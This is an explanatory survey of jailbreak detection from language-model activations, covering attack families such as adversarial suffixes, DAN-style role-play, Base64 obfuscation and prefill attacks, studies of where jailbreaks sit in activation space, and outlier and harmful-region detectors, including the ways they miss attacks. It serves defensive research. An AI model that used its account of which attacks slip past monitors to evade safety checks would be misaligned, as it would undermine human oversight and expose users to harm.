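# Detecting jailbreaks from a language model's activations by outlier detection or by learned harmful regions

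## Jailbreaks, activations and two ways to detect an attack

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a large language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for help with weapons or fraud. Jailbreak detectors are meant to spot these prompts, ideally before the model starts to answer. Many recent detectors use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the prompt, rather than the prompt's wording. Some learn what activations normal prompts produce and flag any prompt whose activations are far from those. Others learn where the activations of harmful requests lie and flag any prompt whose activations fall in that region.

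*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a precise definition of a jailbreak. An attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to refuse (one of the paper's milder examples asks about tools for cutting down a stop sign) and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P. Wei and colleagues did not grade the quality of the answer.

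Three years later, jailbreaks still work, but much better on some models than on others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI with 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the combinations worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Eighteen did so against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none did against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's testers report finding vulnerabilities in every system they tried, although the expert effort needed differed 40-fold between two models released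 six months apart.

### Three families of attack

An adversarial suffix is a string that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a harmful request. The attacker picks a target opening for the answer, typically a phrase of agreement, and the search changes the suffix step by step until the model is likely to begin that way. For a request $x$, a suffix $S$ and a target opening $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, the search minimises

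$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, S, y^*_{<t}),$$

a quantity that shrinks as the model assigns the target opening a higher probability. Nothing in this objective rewards readable text, so the suffix often looks like gibberish. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, note that suffixes optimised for this goal alone also produce anomalous activations, which makes them easy to detect.

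Role-play jailbreaks place the harmful request inside a fluent story, persona or scenario. The widely shared "DAN" prompt of 2023 gave the model dense instructions for playing a character. A newer design, collected by Timm and colleagues, presents an excerpt from an invented technical handbook with a gap in a late chapter where the harmful content belongs. These prompts read like ordinary writing, and an attacker can have another language model draft and refine them.

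An obfuscated prompt disguises the request itself. The attacker may encode it in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain characters), split its sensitive words into fragments, or translate it into a language that appeared little in the model's safety training. The model can still understand the request. In all three families, "wrapper" means whatever the attacker adds around the original request.

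Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for being safe. An attacker can therefore write a prompt in which refusing means breaking a harmless-looking instruction or producing an implausible continuation, as DAN and other role-play prompts do. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs, such as obfuscated prompts, that it has never learned to refuse.

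Suffixes fit the scheme less neatly. They are designed to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would be odd. Wei and colleagues used the same mechanism when they simply instructed a model to start with such a phrase. But the text of a suffix is also very unlike normal safety-training data.

Real attacks also mix the families. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination. The 67 building blocks that Timm and colleagues collected yield more than a hundred million distinct variants. A detector's training data may include role-play attacks and Base64 attacks but none that combine the two.

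### From a prompt to activations

A language model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. The attention part brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, transforms what has gathered at that one position. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, write the update for the token at position $i$ as

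$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the attention part's contribution at layer $l$ and $m$ is the MLP's. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters for these detectors, is its value for one token at one layer.

Even a short prompt produces many activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined an eight-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In that model, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. A detector has to select from these or condense them.

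The usual choice is the last-token activation, which is the activation at the final token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at a token in the middle of a prompt contains no information about what comes after it. Kulumba and colleagues point out that only the last position has access to the entire input. The model also uses the activation at this position to predict the first word of its answer.

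In a chat model, the last token normally comes from the chat template. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe how this template surrounds the user's words with fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The final marker is identical for every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' activations at that position must come from the text before it. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found that their detector for models that take both images and text did better on the last token than on an average over all tokens or on the last five. They took the activation from a middle layer, where benign and malicious prompts separated best.

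Using the last token is a convention, however, and the choice of position affects what a detector measures. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the template. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for the direction in activation space that best separates harmful from benign requests. He did this twice at the same layer, first using the last token and then using the largest value each coordinate took anywhere in the prompt. Both directions separated the requests well, but they were about 73 degrees apart.

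### Why read activations instead of text

The simplest text filter measures perplexity, roughly how improbable a prompt's wording is, which works for detecting gibberish. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter that flagged about one benign prompt in twenty. On three of four models, it caught every attack from one family of suffixes. Across all twelve attack families, it caught between 12 and 25 percent on average, because most of the other families used fluent language.

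A second language model that judges the prompt's meaning does much better but is expensive to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku screening prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds about 25 percent to the cost of running the system. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can instead reuse the rich representation of the prompt that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe adds about 0.1 percent more computation, a figure they call illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Their best probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier that costs 2 percent as much as the main model. The probes fall well short of the best text classifiers, but they are good enough for a first stage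 that passes only suspicious prompts to a more expensive classifier.

Another advantage is that the last-token activation exists before the model generates anything, so the system can block a prompt without computing an answer or exposing part of one. A text classifier that uses only the prompt can flag it just as early, but needs its own pass over the text. One that classifies the answer can't run until the model has generated some of it.

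However, a defender needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial interface rarely have. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that nobody had yet attacked their probes directly, and an attacker who knows the detector is a much harder test.

### Two questions about a prompt

A one-class detector uses a prompt's activation to test whether the prompt is unlike normal ones. It is trained only on benign prompts. From their activations it estimates what is normal, for example as a mean and a spread, and it flags any prompt whose activation lies far from that. Hua and colleagues fitted simple detectors of this type to 414 benign samples. The method is appealing because the defender needs no examples of attacks and so does not depend on having seen the right ones.

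The defender can instead check whether a prompt resembles known harmful ones. A harmful-region classifier needs labelled examples of harmful and benign prompts, and it flags a prompt whose activations fall on the harmful side of a boundary or close to the harmful examples. Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. The harmful examples do not have to be jailbreaks. Llorente-Saguer's were plain requests with no jailbreak wrapper, whereas Cunningham and colleagues rewrote many of theirs with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. A defender who trains on plain requests to catch jailbreaks is assuming that a wrapped request's activations still land near those of the unwrapped one.

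The two questions can have different answers for the same prompt. A request to explain a pasted block of Base64 is unusual but probably harmless, and a one-class detector may well flag it. Hua and colleagues found that detectors trained only on benign data characteristically mistake unfamiliar harmless prompts for malicious ones. A harmful-region classifier has more trouble with safety-adjacent benign prompts, which are harmless but contain words or topics typical of harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

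The two methods may also miss different attacks. A one-class detector might miss a fluent role-play prompt because it resembles ordinary requests for fiction. A classifier might miss a harmful request in a new wrapper because the wrapper moves it away from every harmful example in its training data. Attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation are by definition outliers relative to the safety training data, but they may not be outliers among the prompts that ordinary users send, so a one-class detector will not necessarily catch them. Researchers disagree about where jailbreaks lie relative to other prompts in activation space.

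The training data does not always show which approach a detector takes. Zhang and colleagues fit the final stage of their detector only to benign prompts, which makes that stage an outlier detector, but its input features come from comparing each prompt with a reference bank of benign and harmful prompts.

### Measuring a detector

Nearly all of these detectors output a score, and the system flags a prompt when its score exceeds a threshold the defender chooses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts flagged. To aim for a particular FPR, the defender scores a set of benign prompts and places the threshold so that only that share lies above it. For example, with 10,000 benign prompts and a target of 1 percent, the defender places the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that 100 prompts score above it.

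Suppose a detector gives these scores to 100 benign prompts and 20 attacks.

| Score | Benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 92 | 0 |

If the system flags every score of 9 or more, it catches 4 of the 20 attacks and wrongly flags one of the 100 benign prompts, a TPR of 20 percent at an FPR of 1 percent. If it flags every score of 6 or more, it catches 19 attacks and wrongly flags 8 benign prompts, which raises the TPR to 95 percent and the FPR to 8 percent. Researchers call that 8 percent the FPR at 95% TPR. It measures the false alarms a defender must accept to catch nearly all attacks.

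AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the attack has the higher score in 1,868 of the 2,000 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.934. This is high, even though the detector misses four attacks in five at a 1 percent FPR.

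The example is invented, but the effect is common. Tehabsim and colleagues tested the detector built by Zhang and colleagues on one family of suffix attacks against the model Llama-2 and measured an AUROC of 0.942. The detector caught 11 percent of the attacks at an FPR of 5.4 percent and all of them at 7.6 percent, because most of the attacks scored just below the threshold for the lower FPR. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would deploy because they would flag a third or a half of all benign users.

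TPR counts attack prompts whether or not they would have worked, so a high TPR does not directly measure how much harm was prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

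## Where benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts lie in activation space

A one-class detector can catch only jailbreaks whose activations lie outside the region of normal prompts. A harmful-region classifier can catch only those whose activations lie close to those of plain harmful requests, or at least on the same side of its decision boundary. An attack could meet both conditions or neither. In 2024, several groups began studying where jailbreaks lie in activation space, mostly with a hundred or fewer prompts of each kind, and their results conflicted.

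### Early maps from small samples

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, recorded the last-token activations at a model's final layer for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar length and format. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which these activations varied most. On three Llama models, the two groups separated clearly along these directions. On Llama-2-7B, the directions captured about half of the total variation, and 86 percent of that half was between the groups. The groups overlapped on Gemma-7B, which had no explicit safety training according to Lin and colleagues.

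Lin and colleagues placed three kinds of attack on the same map. GCG is the standard automated search for adversarial suffixes, AutoDAN evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies. The table gives each group's average position on Llama-2-7B, calculated from the distances they reported. The scale runs from 0 percent at the centre of the plain harmful prompts to 100 percent at the centre of the harmless ones.

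| Attack | Before the attack | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 17% | 49% |
| PAIR | 6% | 59% | 68% |

For each method, successful attacks had moved further towards the harmless side than failed ones. But the average prompt with a successful suffix had moved only halfway, and failed PAIR prompts had moved further than successful GCG prompts, so position along this line can't be the only factor in whether the model complies. It still seems to matter, because when Lin and colleagues changed the GCG search to reward movement towards the harmless side, its success rate on Llama-2-13B rose from 26 to 62 percent.

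*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether this movement reflects a change in how harmful the prompt appears to the model. The study covered 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four models. Each model's harmfulness vector was its mean activation on harmful questions minus its mean activation on harmless rewrites, taken at the tag that ends the instruction. The study measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations of jailbreaks (1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). Successful jailbreaks usually lowered the similarity, but the size of the drop did not correspond to the success rate. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops, yet worked on only 33 percent of requests to Vicuna-13B. An "evil confidant" persona worked on 97 percent of requests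 to Qwen-14B with a much smaller drop.

Ball and colleagues subtracted each plain request's activation from that of its jailbroken version and found that the differences clustered by type of jailbreak. This held even for GCG, which used a different gibberish suffix for each request. The average differences for the various types had cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so they shared a component. Subtracting one type's average difference from the activations while the model ran also stopped most attacks of other types. On average, at most 14 percent of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57 to 71 percent after subtracting a random vector of the same length.

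*EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) plotted 60 benign prompts, 60 harmful prompts and 60 jailbreaks at successive layers. At layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks lay close to the harmful prompts. By layer 12 they had begun to move towards the benign ones, and by layers 28 and 32 they lay near the boundary or were scattered across the space. Zhao, Dou and Huang suggest that early layers represent what a prompt is about, while later layers prepare the wording of the answer. This would explain the shift, because a jailbreak has the same subject as a harmful request, but its answer is expected to open like the answer to a benign one ("Sure, here is").

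The same study trained a classifier at each layer to separate real chatbot prompts that were benign from harmful ones that the model refused. It then tested the classifiers on harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Accuracy exceeded 80 percent at layers up to the twelfth and fell at later layers. If this result generalizes, a harmful-region classifier can work well as long as it uses activations from an early enough layer.

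### A larger sample and a different map

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, blamed the disagreements on small samples. They collected 20,000 benign prompts, 8,556 plain harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods, for a total of 32,507. They ran them all through one model, Vicuna-7B, and kept the last-token activation at every layer.

Three earlier plots looked different when redrawn with more data. In the first, most jailbreaks fell among the benign prompts when there were 100 prompts of each type, but about half fell among the harmful ones when there were 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts. In the second, which used the *EEG-Defender* sample size of 60 per type, jailbreaks lay close to benign prompts, but with 500 per type they lay apart from both groups. In the third, jailbreaks lay between the two groups, but with 500 per type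 they gathered on the harmful side.

Plots like these are unreliable at around 100 prompts, partly because methods such as PCA choose their axes from the data, so adding prompts changes the axes as well as the number of points. Where jailbreaks lie is still unclear with more data, because the larger plots also conflict. One shows jailbreaks split between the benign and harmful groups, another shows them outside both, and another shows them on the harmful side.

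Gao and colleagues made their main map with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The plain harmful prompts formed a contained cluster, and most jailbreaks lay in separate regions outside it. This shift began in the first layers and was largest in the low and middle ones. In the middle layers the jailbreaks came closer to the benign prompts, and in the deepest layers some overlapped with the harmful cluster.

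They also measured this without a picture. At each layer they drew a ball with centre $c$ and radius $r$ that contained 80 percent of the plain harmful activations. For a set $A$ of jailbreak activations, the share inside the ball is

$$\rho = \frac{|\{a \in A : \lVert a - c \rVert \le r\}|}{|A|}.$$

This share stayed below 0.4, half the share for plain harmful requests. A detector that flags only prompts close to known harmful examples would therefore miss most of these attacks. A classifier with a flat boundary might catch more of them, because a prompt can be outside the ball and still on the harmful side of the boundary. Gao and colleagues did not report how many benign prompts the ball contains, so we can't tell from this figure how well being inside the ball would work as a test for harm.

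Gao and colleagues also concluded that harmful and benign activations are not linearly separable in most layers, meaning that no flat boundary divides them. A two-dimensional map is weak evidence for this, because two groups that a flat boundary separates perfectly in 4,096 dimensions can overlap when projected onto two. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the full activations of Llama-2-7B. From around the tenth layer on, the classifiers reached about 99 percent accuracy on new prompts, although the matched harmful and safe prompts were less varied than Gao's.

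### The random-shift test

Gao and colleagues proposed that the harmful cluster has a "safety boundary": inside it the model refuses, and a jailbreak works by pushing the activation out. To test this without any jailbreak, they ran plain harmful requests and replaced the activation $a$ at a single layer with

$$a' = a + d\,u,$$

where $u$ is a randomly chosen vector of length 1 and $d$ sets how far the activation moves.

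Gao and colleagues let the model finish its answer and recorded how often it refused. With no shift, it refused more than 99 percent of the time. As the shift distance grew, the refusal rate fell slowly, then steeply over a narrow range, then slowly again. At the first layer, the steep drop came between distances of 10 and 20. They used the distance where the rate fell fastest as their estimate of where the boundary lies, and this distance increased with layer depth.

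The steep fall is evidence that refusal depends on the activation staying within some region, but the region's shape is less clear. In one example, the model refused to write a script for exploiting software flaws after a shift of 5, agreed after 30, refused again after 80, and began a slide presentation on the subject after 100. The scoring is also crude. It identifies refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so if the shift produces nonsense without such a phrase, the answer can count as a successful deception.

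The boundary poorly matches the results of actual attacks. Without any defence, Vicuna refused 82 percent of the prompts from AdvPrompter, which supplied nearly half of the jailbreaks, and about 59 percent of the attack prompts across the six methods with published refusal rates. Many activations on the map therefore come from attacks that failed.

Gao and colleagues also built a defence that pulls outlying coordinates back towards the harmful average, and they report that it moved every type of jailbreak entirely inside the ball. The defence raised refusals of prompts with individually fitted GCG suffixes from 5 to 98 percent, but refusals of AutoDAN's fluent prompts only from 2.5 to 21 percent, so being inside the ball evidently isn't enough to make the model refuse.

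### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In all of these maps, the model refused most of the plain harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. A jailbreak's shift towards the harmless group may therefore mean that the model represents it as less harmful, or only that the model represents it as more like a prompt to answer.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations by studying harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, all without jailbreak wrappers. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for answered harmful instructions lay closer to those for other harmful instructions, and the activations for refused harmless instructions lay closer to those for other harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after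 the fixed markers of the chat template, activations instead clustered by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama-2, the harm direction, taken from the first position, and the refusal direction, taken from the second, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse it, so they needed another test to tell the two apart. They added a question to each instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

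A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The respondent conceded that the refusal direction may only make the model produce words that express refusal, a shallower effect than making it decline. This casts more doubt on the label "refusal" than on the separation between harmfulness and refusal, since the two directions still had opposite effects on the same question.

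Jailbreak prompts consistently scored low on refusal in this analysis, but some still scored high on harmfulness. The harmful-region approach could therefore still work for those attacks if the detector uses activations from the right position. The 2024 maps may also show refusal rather than harmfulness, because most of them used activations from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. Ball and colleagues had anticipated this problem and repeated their measurement with a harmfulness vector averaged over the whole instruction. The drop in harmfulness was then smaller on three of their four models.

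### Which attacks leave the harm signal intact

Role-play has the best evidence. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into the same role-play wrapper. Let $r$ be the average difference between the harmful and benign activations without the wrapper, and $\delta$ the same difference with it. The score

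$$\frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

is near 1 if the wrapper leaves the contrast intact along its original direction and near 0 if it removes it. Across three model families and four wrappers, the contrast stayed strong at the tokens of the request and weakened at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Where a comparison was possible, it was weaker in cases where the wrapper had overturned a refusal than in cases where the model still refused. Reversing selected changes that the wrapper had made at those last tokens brought refusals back, so the weakening is probably part of how the attack works.

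Chowdhury and colleagues compared wrapped harmful requests with wrapped benign ones. A wrapper could move both far from their plain versions while preserving the difference between them, so a detector whose boundary was fitted to plain requests might put both on the same side. Computing the study's averages also requires knowing where the request is in the prompt, and a detector would have to locate it in each new wrapper.

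Other attacks behave differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions for successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, using DAN for role-play, PAIR for rewriting and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as computer code. It found the following pattern at layer 27, before the model began its answer.

| Prompt | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Active | Active |
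| Benign | Inactive | Inactive |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The CodeAttack prompts lay close to the benign ones, so a detector using either direction would have missed them. The harm signal returned once the model was writing its answer. DAN and PAIR then clustered with ordinary harmful answers, and CodeAttack separated from the benign ones, though less strongly. A detector limited to the prompt can't use this later signal. The choice of layer also matters, because Chua and colleagues found the harm and refusal directions closely entangled at layer 12.

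Style may partly explain the result for PAIR. Chua and colleagues derived their directions from ordinary chat prompts and AdvBench, a set of bluntly worded harmful instructions, and PAIR rewrites prompts to remove that blunt wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows how much phrasing can matter. It studies prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A small Qwen model complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests under this attack, but a probe for harm still scored those requests 0.975 on average, about the same as refused requests (0.966) and far above benign ones (0.055). The same probe averaged 0.97 on AdvBench-style phrasing but only 0.49 on unsafe prompts with different phrasing. Training it on more varied harmful prompts raised its sensitivity, but also raised its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous from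 12 to 64 percent.

It is also hard to measure harmfulness separately from refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. A classifier that read the answer positions before any text appeared there detected harmfulness whether the model went on to refuse or comply. But a tenth of the benign prompts that the model refused scored above 0.917, so refusal probably contributes to the score.

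### Traces across layers

He and colleagues tested seven attacks on five models. Their probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, and some as harmful in later layers. These results count against the idea that early layers represent jailbreaks as harmful and later layers do not, and suggest nearly the opposite. On Llama-2-7B, the probes classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers. They classified prompts from DeepInception, which places a request inside nested fictional scenes, as safe at every layer.

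The reversal has several possible causes. The probes in *JailbreakScope* were less accurate in the earliest layers, where they classified most attacks as safe, and the two studies used different training prompts. In later layers, the probes may also detect refusal as well as harm. *JailbreakScope* measured activations at the last token, and the directions of two of its three probe types translated to "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" or "cannot" at the other. These probes may therefore classify a DeepInception prompt as safe only because the model is about to answer it.

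In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tested whether jailbreaks differ from benign prompts at each layer, but not whether they more closely resemble benign or harmful prompts. They stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-way array (prompt by token by coordinate) and approximated it with 20 simple components, so that each prompt was described by 20 numbers. Starting in early layers, classifiers trained on those numbers reliably separated jailbreaks from benign prompts in eight models, including one whose refusal training had been removed.

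The differences were small, though. The average size of the activations looked broadly similar for both kinds of prompt, especially on Llama and Mistral, and the deviations appeared only at particular layers and token positions. A classifier can learn these locations from labelled jailbreaks, but a one-class detector has no such labels and may fail to distinguish the deviations from ordinary variation between prompts. The data also consisted mainly of personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, and included no GCG suffixes or PAIR prompts.

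Kadali and Papalexakis then used the trace to try to block attacks on the model without refusal training, by skipping every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This prevented a harmful answer to 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 benign prompts. Most of the 22 failures were persona or role-play prompts, which repeat their instructions throughout the text.

### What each kind of detector can assume

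A harmful-region classifier can probably find a usable harm signal at the request tokens of many role-play prompts, but the signal may not last to the end of the prompt, and code disguises and thorough rewrites may remove it entirely. A compact ball around plain harmful requests would be a poor model of the harmful region, since most of Gao's jailbreaks fell outside such a ball. Training the classifier on wrapped requests, both harmful and benign, would partly address these problems, but its performance would then depend on which wrappers the defender has seen.

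Wrappers shift activations in consistent ways and jailbreaks often form regions of their own, which is encouraging for a one-class detector. But jailbreaks outside the harmful cluster aren't necessarily outside the benign one, and on several of these maps they moved towards benign prompts. A one-class detector depends on how far jailbreaks lie from a broad sample of ordinary prompts, relative to how much those prompts vary, and none of the studies measured this. Gao's benign prompts all came from Alpaca, a set of curated instructions, and a harmless user's long fantasy role-play might lie as far from those as a jailbreak does.

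## How one-class detectors model normal prompts and flag outliers

A defender builds a one-class detector by collecting benign prompts, recording an activation for each, and fitting a statistical model to those activations. The model then scores each new prompt, with higher scores for activations farther from the benign ones.

The defender then sets the threshold at the $1-\beta$ quantile of the scores of benign prompts, for a target FPR of $\beta$. These prompts should be held out from fitting, because a fitted model usually gives its training data lower scores than new data of the same kind. The defender can choose the FPR in advance, at least for prompts like the held-out ones, but can learn the TPR only by testing the detector on attacks.

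### Five ways to score a prompt

The simplest common score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $z$ be the new prompt's activation, $\mu$ the mean of the benign activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The distance is

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

The inverse covariance matrix shrinks distances in directions where benign prompts vary a lot and stretches them where benign prompts vary little. A prompt can therefore be far from the mean and still count as normal, if benign prompts also vary a lot in that direction.

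This rescaling can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using vectors from a separate text-embedding model rather than a chatbot's activations. Straight-line distance from the safe mean gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. Mahalanobis distance also has a long record outside jailbreak detection. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), it was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD, a benchmark covering seven kinds of language model misbehavior.

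Mahalanobis distance treats the benign prompts as one cloud around a centre. A k-nearest-neighbour detector instead uses the distance from the new activation to the k-th closest benign example. This lets it handle benign prompts that form several clusters, but the defender has to store the examples and search them. A variant called the local outlier factor compares the density of examples around the new activation with the density around its neighbours, so a modest gap counts for more next to a dense cluster.

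A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the benign examples, and the boundary can curve to fit their shape. The setting $\nu$ limits the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. The score measures how far outside the boundary a new prompt lies.

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. The score is the reconstruction error $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2$, where $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt version of $z$. A network trained only on benign inputs should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly.

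An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random coordinate until every point stands alone. Outliers take fewer splits to isolate than points in a crowded region, so a low average number of splits over many random trees means a high outlier score. A defender can also apply any of these methods to other inputs. For example, Zhang and colleagues run an outlier detector on a prompt's path across layers.

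### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two coordinates. The activations of benign prompts have a mean of (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the two coordinates vary independently. The Mahalanobis distance of a point $(a, b)$ from the mean is then $\sqrt{(a/3)^2 + (b/1)^2}$. With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag about 1.1 percent of benign prompts if their activations followed a normal distribution.

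| Prompt | Position | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain harmful request | (0, 4) | 4.00 | Flagged correctly |
| B: unfamiliar benign prompt | (12, 0) | 4.00 | Flagged wrongly |
| C: subtle jailbreak | (3, 1) | 1.41 | Missed |
| D: strange-looking jailbreak | (12, 1) | 4.12 | Flagged correctly |

B is 12 units from the centre in the first coordinate, and A is 4 units from it in the second, so B is three times as far away in straight-line distance. Both have the same Mahalanobis distance because each is four standard deviations from the centre.

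A different threshold wouldn't fix the errors. A and B have the same score, so any threshold that catches the harmful request also flags the harmless one. To catch C, the defender would have to lower the threshold below 1.41, which would flag about 37 percent of benign prompts.

More varied training data would help with B, but it could also let the jailbreak D through. Suppose the defender adds many harmless prompts like B and the standard deviation of the first coordinate rises from 3 to 6. The distance of B falls to 2 and that of D to 2.24, so both pass. The detector had flagged D because its first coordinate was unusual, like B's. D's shift in the second coordinate, where the harmful request A stands out, was too small to trigger an alarm.

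### Thousands of dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and this causes two problems for the Mahalanobis distance. One is estimating the covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a sample of 414 prompts varies in at most 413 directions. In all the others the estimated spread is zero, so the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. A standard remedy, which Hua and colleagues use for small datasets, is to blend the estimate with a matrix that has the same spread in every direction:

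$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{sample}})}{d}\,I.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, the fraction is the average variance per coordinate, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the blend.

The other problem is that small deviations in thousands of directions add up and can hide a large deviation in one. Ganguly and colleagues plotted 10,000 safe texts as vectors of 1,024 numbers and found that 90 percent lay in a thin shell around the mean, with the middle nearly empty. In an ideal normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,024 and has a standard deviation of about 45. A jailbreak that moved four standard deviations in a single direction would add only 16 to the squared distance, although the same shift was enough to raise an alarm in the two-dimensional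 example.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by measuring distance in fewer directions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A typical activation of 4,096 numbers becomes a list of 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active. Similar prompts tend to activate the same features.

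The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, clusters the benign prompts and keeps only the features that are active most often. It scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only those features. A second version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to keep for each cluster, adjusts the autoencoder slightly to suit that cluster and uses reconstruction error as the score. The table gives AUROCs for separating safe from unsafe inputs, with a supervised linear probe for comparison.

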